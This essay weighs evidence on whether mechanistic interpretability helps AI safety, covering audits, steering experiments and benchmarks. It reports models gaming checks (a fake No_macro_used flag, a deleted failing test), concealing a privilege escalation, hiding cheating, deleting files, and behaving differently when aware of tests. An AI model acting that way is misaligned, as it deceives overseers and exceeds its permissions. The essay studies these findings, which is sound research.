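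Planted flaws can favour tools that examine a model's internals too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and others, who found that narrow training leaves easily readable traces in a model's activations. An AI investigator inferred what the training was about significantly more accurately by comparing activations from before and after it than by prompting the model. A flaw that emerges gradually from ordinary training may leave no such trace, and outside auditors may not have an earlier version of the model for comparison.

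### Whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well because of the test

Developers who assess a new model have no planted flaw to check their findings against. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it examined the model's internals because the model often remarked that it was being tested. According to Fortune (2025), it told its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Models that make such remarks rarely misbehave in the same conversation. Testers could discard those conversations, but a model might also recognise a test without mentioning it and behave better as a result, which its answers alone would not reveal.

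According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. In scenarios designed to elicit misconduct, features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among those whose activity had increased most. For one set of scenarios, the researchers measured activity only on the prompt, so the model's own remarks about tests could not have caused the increase.

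They then used steering to test whether these features affected the model's behavior. They chose 14 directions, ten from the autoencoder and four from pairs of prompts, such as a pair in which one prompt introduced a fictional scenario and the other a real one.

The researchers suppressed each direction in turn while the model responded to 100 tempting scenarios. Without steering, it mentioned the test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention the test less often. Suppressing some of them also led to misconduct, in at most 8–9% of scenarios and usually in 5% or fewer. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten randomly chosen features with the same strength, and the model never misbehaved.

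The control makes it unlikely that just any strong disturbance would have had the same effect. But 8–9% is the highest of 14 results, so it overstates the typical effect, and the model's predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios without steering. Suppression produced misconduct in only one or a few of 50 cases in scenarios about sabotaging research, and in none in scenarios about financial crime.

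In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a company's AI assistant that learns an inspection is coming and can delete incriminating files without leaving a record. The model normally refused to delete them, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction in its activations associated with being tested, it deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of the test had contributed to the refusal, although Anthropic acknowledges that steering might have impaired the model's reasoning instead. The direction might also have represented a tendency to behave well along with awareness of tests.

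The evidence was weaker without steering. The researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model and checked whether four of the features predicted which ones contained misconduct. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features predicted misconduct only slightly better than chance.

The researchers also compared the model with Claude Sonnet 4 using only the scores each gives to possible next tokens. They exaggerated the difference between the two:

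amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score).

Setting α = 0 gives the new model, and larger values push the result further from the old one. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more often, and earlier in its responses. This method needs no features or activations, so the claim that the newer model was more sensitive to tests did not depend on interpretability, though the claim that unspoken sensitivity affected its behavior did.

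The study did not uncover a dangerous model hidden behind good behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* stresses that the steered model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, reached a similar view, partly because the model also behaved better in situations that could easily arise in normal use, where it could not have known it was being tested.

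The problem affected how Anthropic reported on its next model. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage from the Claude Haiku 4.5 system card in which the company declines to publish full results for scenarios involving blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for a crime. Haiku often wrote that it recognised the scenarios, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it did not write this. The decision therefore rested mainly on what Haiku wrote, and partly on the possibility that it recognised other scenarios without mentioning it.

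### Watching Claude Mythos Preview during training

Anthropic first used a model's internals to monitor its training on a large scale in 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers chose autoencoder features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating. They periodically sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which one of these features was more active than in 99% of a reference set. Another Claude model sorted the flagged transcripts and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those in which Mythos Preview was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying ones.

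A feature for strategic manipulation led auditors to an episode in which the model searched a computer for the files that determined how its work would be scored. Features for stealth and bypassing security led them to another, in which the model could not complete a task in a web browser and found an unintended way to run commands on the computer.

These were real problems, and Anthropic sometimes corrected the training as a result. But the searches and commands were also in the transcripts, where a person or another language model could have read them. Anthropic does not say how many of the same episodes such a reader would have found. The number of flags also does not measure how well the method worked, because a 99% threshold flags about one in a hundred ordinary transcripts for every feature.

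Examining internals was more useful for learning what the model had represented about its own actions. In one session, an early version inserted code into a configuration file to gain privileges it was not supposed to have. The code then erased itself, which the model explained in a comment as an innocent way to keep later file comparisons clean. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active as the model did this. The activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to summarise activations in words, described one step as "cleanup to avoid detection". It is similar to the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6.

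In another session, researchers had told the model not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying feature was active at that point, which suggests an accident. Once the answer was visible, features for cheating became active, and the model submitted the answer without disclosing its source. It also widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. The features helped to distinguish the accident from the deception, but a careful reader would have noticed the deception without them, because the model wrote that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

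In the *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, Anthropic concludes that the model was aware of deceiving people in such episodes, even where its output and written reasoning left this unclear. The conclusion depends on the labels and the verbaliser, which can invent details. Anthropic trusts a verbaliser's description more when the same concept recurs across many tokens. Repetition makes a random error less likely but would not expose a mistake the verbaliser makes consistently.

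The card describes a more complicated effect than Astral Codex Ten's account, in which blocking the security features made the model more aggressive. In one episode, the model searched a running program's memory for credentials it had not received. Strengthening the feature for unsafe and risky code made the model stop and refuse. Weakening it also reduced the searching, because the model no longer considered it and tried ordinary methods instead. The feature seems to represent both the forbidden action and a warning against it. In other settings, moderate strengthening made misconduct more likely, while greater strengthening made it less likely. An alarm based on this feature could therefore go off when the model is about to hold back from misconduct.

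### Awareness that the model did not mention

Anthropic also estimated how often Mythos Preview recognised a test without saying so. In its automated behavioural tests, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no sign of awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, which the model usually did not mention. In about 2,700 turns from the company's own coding sessions, the verbaliser found signs of awareness in seven, or roughly 0.3%.

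The comparison with ordinary sessions is a useful control because a tool that reported tests everywhere would have reported them there too. But routine coding differs from a high-stakes test in other ways, and the tool might raise more false alarms in serious situations that aren't tests. Anthropic also built a linear probe for test awareness, which agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. Both tools may have detected something real, but these figures don't show which was right when they disagreed.

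In one training episode, a task prohibited macros, small programs that automate steps in a document. The model used them anyway and set an unused variable, No_macro_used, to True. The verbaliser's output described this as an attempt to fool whatever checked the work, although the model had written nothing about a checker. In another episode, the model deleted a test file that its changes had broken, and the verbaliser's output repeatedly mentioned worry about how a grader would react.

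These examples plausibly show reasoning in the model's internals that the transcript omitted. But the odd variable would make a reader suspicious, and the instructions in the second episode had mentioned a reward. The autoencoder had no feature for awareness of a grader, which Anthropic attributes to the autoencoder's limits. The researchers also did not test whether the unspoken reasoning affected what the model did.

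Anthropic repeated this kind of monitoring for Claude Opus 4.7. In the later system card for Claude Mythos 5, it again concludes from the model's internals that the model is aware that some reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Anthropic made all these assessments itself, and it also trained the models, built the tools and chose which episodes to publish. It has reported results that reflect badly on its models and methods, which makes its reporting more credible. But no second team has assessed the same models by behaviour alone, so nobody can count the problems that only the internal methods found.

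### Looking for the cause of bad behaviour

Examining a model's internals can also help explain a problem that is already known. In 2025, researchers found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's activations before and after such training. They found features associated with characters who behave badly. One, which they called a toxic persona, controlled the effect most strongly, and its activity helped predict which models would have the problem.

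This is a better explanation than "training on bad code makes models bad" because it shows why the damage spreads. The training strengthens a kind of character that also behaves badly elsewhere. But people had already discovered the problem from the model's answers, and a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. A developer could have tried that repair without knowing about the feature.

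In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic looked for causes of misconduct in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. For each emotion, they computed a direction in the model's activations by subtracting the average over all the emotions from the average over that emotion's stories, then removing patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. To check that the directions did not merely detect emotional words, they varied only the dose in a message from someone who had taken a painkiller. Activity along the directions changed as the dose became dangerous.

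The directions affected the model's choices. When the researchers asked which of two activities it preferred, strengthening the "blissful" direction on an activity raised that activity's rating by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess. If the model had liked two activities equally, it would then choose the steered one about 77% of the time. Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything, but, more importantly for safety, they report that emotion directions affect how often it cheats on tasks, attempts blackmail or flatters users. Strengthening desperation made cheating and blackmail more common.

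Anthropic found a related pattern in Mythos Preview. Activity associated with desperation rose as the model repeatedly failed at a task, then fell after it cheated on the test. A developer could use a signal like this as an early warning of cheating if it stays low when a model struggles without cheating.

But when Anthropic studied destructive actions by Mythos Preview, such as deleting files that the user had not asked it to delete, it found that strengthening the model's representations of "peaceful" and "relaxed" made these actions more common. Strengthening frustration and paranoia made them less common, apparently because the model stopped to deliberate. Even without steering, positive emotion representations were more active than usual in the steps before a destructive action, and negative ones were less active. The researchers described this result as somewhat unexpected, and it would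 have been hard to guess from the model's output. It may help developers decide which situations to test.

The researchers had less success explaining how training had produced the bad behaviour. Cheating and excessive initiative became more common later in training, but the effects of individual features kept changing, so it was difficult to attribute the increase to any of them. Searching the training data for phrases and commands typical of the behaviour was more informative than examining the model's internals. In some cases the search revealed the cause, which was training examples that had rewarded something very similar.

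### A web agent that invents buttons

Independent researchers have run into similar limits with a smaller model. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it carried out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model received a list of available actions, but in 32.6% of 2,071 cases it chose one that was not on the list, such as typing into a search box that did not exist.

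A linear probe on the model's activations could often predict the mistake before the model began to write. Given one invented action and one valid action, the probe ranked them correctly 80% of the time. Steering along a probe's direction corrected as many as 85% of invented actions but turned 7% of valid ones into mistakes. At these rates, steering 1,000 actions would cut the invented ones from 326 to about 96.

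Aghzal and colleagues could not find a mechanism behind this success. Their best intervention on particular attention heads and perceptrons corrected only 8.9% of the mistakes, and disturbing any single component did not reproduce the model's natural mistakes. Most of the top features from a sparse autoencoder had no obvious connection with the behaviour. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary text, which may contain few of the concepts a model needs to use a website.

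Patching was difficult because, unlike the prompts about the Louvre and the Colosseum, two steps on the web usually differ in the page, the task and the model's previous actions. The researchers tried to create matched pairs by removing the action the model had chosen, but the model then invented an action only 38% of the time, and the two runs soon had little in common. In about half the valid steps, the model had used the same page element before, so it could recover the right action from its history even when the researchers corrupted the list.

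The steering direction also depended on formatting that should not have mattered. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a common data format, the probes became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. A developer who did not know why the direction worked could not have predicted this, which supports Gao's argument for deeper understanding.

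A developer would not need a probe to catch these mistakes, because an ordinary program can check whether an action is on the list before the model carries it out. Examining the model's internals would be more useful for mistakes that are harder to check, such as clicking a real button that does the wrong thing. Aghzal and colleagues counted any action on the list as valid, so their results do not show whether a probe could detect such mistakes.

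## Which tests would settle the dispute

Defenders and sceptics can both cite the audits as support, because nobody agreed in advance what would count as success. Researchers have proposed several standards for judging interpretability, but most suit only one of the three meanings of "useful". A method can therefore meet one standard and fail another, as when a probe detects harmful requests without showing how the model recognises them.

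### Standards from inside the field

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field needs better criteria for success more than new methods. It calls research actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not have made otherwise, in pursuit of a goal outside interpretability. The paper judges research by how precisely researchers describe the action and how well they have tested it. A method for correcting facts in a model scores high on both if researchers have published the steps and measured the results, while a remark that a finding "could inform safety research" scores low. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, reviewers flagged 21.8% of submissions as not actionable enough.

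Orgad and colleagues complain that researchers usually compare interpretability methods with one another rather than with prompting or further training. They cite the researcher Stephen Casper, who argued in 2023 that weak evaluation was holding back practical tools. To an engineer, an explanation is one of many ways to fix a problem. Suppose an image classifier often mislabels people with dark skin. One engineer spends months finding the neurons responsible and edits them, while another notices that the training photographs include few such people and adds more. The better method is the one that corrects more mistakes with fewer side effects, even if it reveals nothing about the neurons.

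Orgad and colleagues do not want to hold all research to this standard. They accept David Bau's argument for curiosity-driven work, that nobody yet knows which techniques will turn out to be useful. They also mention a study that found new chess concepts inside AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters, a use unrelated to repairing a model. But their definition makes actionability hard to establish, because learning what people would have done without an explanation requires observing a comparable group that doesn't have it.

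Barez and colleagues propose judging every method on five dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the parts that a method ranks as important really have large effects? | Correlation between the method's scores and the measured effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of prompts on which changing those parts matters |
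| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that should make no difference? | Agreement between repeated runs, or between paraphrases of a prompt |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance without the parts, and with only the parts |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in their predictions or repairs |

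Causal validity needs more than one number, because a circuit can be sufficient without being necessary:

necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit / full performance)

sufficiency = performance with only the circuit / full performance

Suppose a model names 90% of capitals correctly, 60% when researchers remove a proposed circuit, and 81% when only that circuit is working. The circuit's sufficiency is 81/90 = 90%, but its necessity is only 1 − 60/90 = 33%, because the rest of the model can name most of the capitals without it. Specificity is the circuit's effect on the target behaviour divided by its total effect on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If removing the circuit lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points on capitals and 10 on currencies, its specificity is 30/40 = 75%, but researchers who hadn't tested currencies would have reported 100%.

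Barez and colleagues acknowledge that other measures might be as good, that their thresholds for success are somewhat arbitrary, and that applying the whole framework would require substantial resources. The framework would still prevent researchers from reporting only their best numbers. But only one of its five dimensions concerns what people can do with an explanation, so a method could score perfectly on the other four without being useful to anyone.

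### A benchmark for finding the right parts

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) makes some of these measurements comparable between methods by fixing the models, data and scoring for four tasks. These include school science questions and the choice between two names that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small. The benchmark also has a private test set, so researchers can't tune a method to the final questions.

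In one part of the benchmark, methods compete to find circuits. The score for each circuit is

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where m measures how strongly the model, or what remains of it, prefers the right answer, and "nothing" means that researchers have replaced the activations of every component. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits of many sizes and average the distance from 1, so that a perfect method scores 0. For the choice between names in Llama 3.1 8B, random circuits score 0.74 and the best methods 0.01. On the harder science questions, random circuits again score 0.74, but the best method manages only 0.18. The methods clearly find something real, though less of it on the more realistic task.

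In the other part, researchers start with a hypothesis about an intermediate step and look for where the model stores it. For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 might carry a one from the units to the tens. If researchers replace the stored carry with its value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The best method overall learns its directions from examples of the hypothesised step. In Llama 3.1 8B, it produced the expected answers 54% of the time on average, and 65% in the best layer. Its average was 88% when the stored value was simply the answer to one of the easier science questions. Either the method cannot isolate the carry, or the model does not add in this way. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

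*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that other researchers have since improved on the original results in both parts. Combining several circuit-finding methods worked well, as did more flexible, non-linear ways of reading activations. These results are evidence of progress on a common scale, which the field rarely had before. But the benchmark measures how well researchers can locate a mechanism, and knowing the location may not be useful.

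### Exact explanations of small domains

A stricter proposal is to aim for "debuggability". Researchers would trace a failure to a mechanism, change that mechanism without disturbing other behaviour, and then prove that the repair works for every input in a limited domain. Programmers can already prove that one routine in a web browser never reads memory it shouldn't, though they can't prove that the whole browser will never crash. Researchers likewise wouldn't try to prove that a model never produces harmful text.

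The network that learned modular addition had a domain small enough for Nanda and colleagues to check all 12,769 sums. For larger domains, formal verification software can check whole sets of inputs without running each one. Attention is difficult for this software, so the approach may need redesigned models or work only for small circuits.

A proof can establish that something is absent, which no sample of prompts can do, but its scope is narrow. A proof that covers every sentence of the form "The capital of the country that contains X is" does not apply when a user asks for the capital in verse. Before anyone can prove that a model gives no harmful answers in some domain, they have to define "harmful" precisely enough for a computer to check.

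### Understanding: predictions about unseen inputs

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict things about it that other people can't. Barez and colleagues measure this by comparing how accurately people predict a model's behaviour with and without an explanation. The result depends heavily on who is in the group without the explanation, because people who know nothing about the model are easy to beat. That group should be people who have spent the same amount of time studying the model's answers.

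In one possible test, two groups study the same behaviour, such as how a model recalls capitals, but only one group can examine the model's internals. A third party then writes new prompts, including some of unfamiliar kinds, and both groups register their predictions before anyone runs the model. Registration prevents them from adjusting their explanations to fit the results. For example, a registered prediction that random letters would not affect Chinchilla's "correct letter" heads would have been partly wrong.

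Most prompts would be too easy to show which group predicts better. Suppose both groups predict whether a model will answer each of 1,000 questions correctly. They agree on 950 and are right about 940 of them. On the other 50, the group with access to the internals is right 35 times and the other group 15 times. Two equally good groups would produce a split at least this uneven less than 1% of the time, even though the overall accuracies are close, at 97.5% and 95.5%. The third party should therefore look for prompts on which the groups are likely to disagree.

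Defenders would have strong evidence if the group with access made better predictions on unfamiliar prompts, for a range of behaviours that the defenders had not chosen. If people who had studied only the answers usually did as well, sceptics would have strong evidence that the explanations, even if true, do not improve predictions. Early results favour the sceptics. Barez and colleagues report that AI investigators gain no clear advantage from current tools for reading internals, such as activation oracles.

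The predictions have to be about the original model. Many methods study a more readable substitute, such as a transcoder, and Barez and colleagues warn that two networks can give the same output by different computations. Winning such a test also wouldn't prove that an explanation is final. In 2023, researchers explained how small networks learn operations from group theory, a branch of algebra that includes modular addition. A second team argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team found gaps in both.

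### Practical help: audits with and without internal tools

Researchers could measure how much interpretability helps in practice by randomly assigning investigators to audit models with or without tools that use the models' internals. Both groups would have access to everything else. AuditBench comes closest to this design. It uses an AI investigator that makes 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools.

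The groups should have equal time and money, but this is hard to ensure. In AuditBench, the investigator stops after writing 25,000 tokens, but Sheshadri and colleagues do not count the output of its tools, some of which call a second model to do much of the work. Internal tools can also take a lot of computing to build. Barez and colleagues note that training cross-layer transcoders for a model with nine billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). If the training takes 5,000 GPU-hours, that adds 500 per audit when the tools are used for ten audits and five when they are used for a thousand. Both figures are valid, but the first would matter more to a developer with one model to check.

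Investigators should also receive some models without a planted flaw. AuditBench allows ten guesses per attempt, which suits a search for leads, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often investigators raise false alarms.

A fair test needs many audits. Suppose investigators succeed in 50% of audits without internal tools and in 70% with them. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power), and at most a 5% chance of announcing one when the tools make no difference. The number of audits each group needs is then

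n = [1.96√(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ = 0.5 and p₂ = 0.7 are the two success rates, and p = 0.6 is their average. This gives (1.358 + 0.570)² / 0.04 ≈ 93 audits per group, or 186 in all. Smaller effects need far more:

| Success without internal tools | Success with internal tools | Audits per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 20 |
| 50% | 80% | 39 |
| 50% | 70% | 93 |
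| 50% | 60% | 388 |

A study with only a handful of teams is unlikely to detect even a sizeable benefit from internal tools. With four teams in each group, a standard exact test finds a significant difference only if all four teams succeed in one group and all four fail in the other. If the true success rates were 70% with the tools and 50% without, the study would find a significant advantage for the tools about 1.5% of the time. About 40% of the time, the teams with the tools would do no better than the others, and sceptics might wrongly conclude that the tools were worthless. The game that Marks and colleagues ran had four teams in all, which was far too few to measure how much the internal tools helped.

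Thirty-one teams could carry out the 186 audits by auditing six models each. But audits by the same team are not independent, and neither are audits of the same flaw. AuditBench has 896 attempts for each set of tools, but they cover only 14 behaviours. One of its tools gives the investigator transcripts from Petri, a program that automatically tests models in preset scenarios. With these transcripts, the investigator identified models that defer to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 using ordinary chat. But it identified models with a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 attempts, compared with 60 using chat. The choice of flaws can therefore determine whether a tool appears to help, so a good trial needs many different flaws as well as many audits.

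A 20-point rise in the audit success rate at equal cost, across varied flaws, would show that internal tools are useful in practice. Sceptics would need more than a statistically insignificant result to show that they are not. With 93 audits per group and equal success rates near 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 14 points either way. That result would rule out a 20-point benefit but not a 10-point one, which could be worth paying for if the flaws were dangerous.

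### Guarantees: a measured miss rate

Before relying on a clean inspection, a developer needs to know how often the method misses flaws. The people who built the method should not choose the flaws for this test, because they will have designed it to catch flaws they had in mind. Sheshadri and colleagues, for instance, refined their tools on 12 models covering six of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench. This was sensible for development, but it makes the benchmark less suitable for estimating how many unfamiliar flaws the tools would miss. An outside body could keep a private collection of flawed models, much as Mueller and colleagues keep private test questions.

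Even a perfect score on a small collection proves little. If a method finds all of n independent flaws, the highest miss rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

A method that catches all 14 flaws in a test could still have a miss rate as high as about 19%, at 95% confidence. It would have to catch 59 in a row to bring that figure below 5%. In the invented example of an inspected model, a clean result lowered the chance of a flaw to 0.1% only if the method caught about 99.1% of flaws. To demonstrate that rate, the method would have to catch 332 flaws in a row, more than 20 times the number of behaviours in AuditBench.

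If a method found nearly all of a model's flaws with few false alarms, even in models trained to evade it, defenders could claim something close to a guarantee. If it missed many flaws in the part of the model that its developers believed they had explained, sceptics would have shown that the explanation cannot support a guarantee. Frequent misses elsewhere would show only that the method covers too little of the model.

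Barez and colleagues give an example of the false confidence such a test would expose. A team examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no circuit for deception and reports that there isn't one, although one may exist in the other 70%. They recommend stating exactly where the team looked, such as reporting that it found no such circuit among the components with the top 10% of importance scores. Such a report would be much more informative if it included a measured miss rate.

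The measurement would not stay valid indefinitely. Barez and colleagues warn that if developers deploy interpretability tools, or researchers publish them online, sufficiently capable models may learn to encode information in ways that are hard to analyze. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the test with new flaws for each generation of models.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

Both audits and miss rates depend on planted flaws, because researchers need to know the right answer. How they plant a flaw greatly affects the results. Averaged over all the tools, AuditBench's investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours.

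Nobody knows which group is more like a model with a natural flaw. Planted flaws may be easier to find, because the training that creates them can leave readable traces. They may also be harder to find, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, and natural flaws come with no such training. Natural flaws also complicate the scoring. Llama 3.3 already had quirks before any were planted, so an investigator could report a real problem and be marked wrong.

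An artificial fault can differ from a natural one, as it did in the web agent that invented buttons. When Aghzal and colleagues amplified one of the model's perceptrons tenfold, the agent wrote meaningless strings of characters. Its natural mistakes were well-formed requests for things a website might plausibly have had, such as a box for searching by make and model. Fully explaining the artificial mistakes would therefore have revealed little about the natural ones.

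Researchers could partly remedy this by collecting flaws that developers discovered only after releasing a model, and giving investigators the model as it was first released. But the investigators may have read about the flaw in the news, or, if they are AIs, in their training data. The collection would also leave out the flaws nobody has noticed, which a guarantee most needs to cover.

### Results that should not decide the matter

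The poor record of sparse autoencoders does not discredit the whole field, because other ways of explaining a model may work better. Black-box tools did better on AuditBench's planted flaws, but they may not always do so. Most of AuditBench's results come from versions of a single model, and behavioural tests may become less reliable as models get better at recognising them.

Defenders of mechanistic interpretability should not rely on a striking discovery if nobody has tried to make it with simpler methods. High scores for reconstruction or readable labels are not enough either, because they don't show that the model uses the features.

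Some disagreements would remain whatever the results. Barez and colleagues point out that knowing how a model refuses requests does not tell anyone which requests it should refuse. They also ask whether developers would still need to understand a model's mechanisms if they could establish by other means that it was safe. Someone who values that understanding for its own sake can answer yes without any test.
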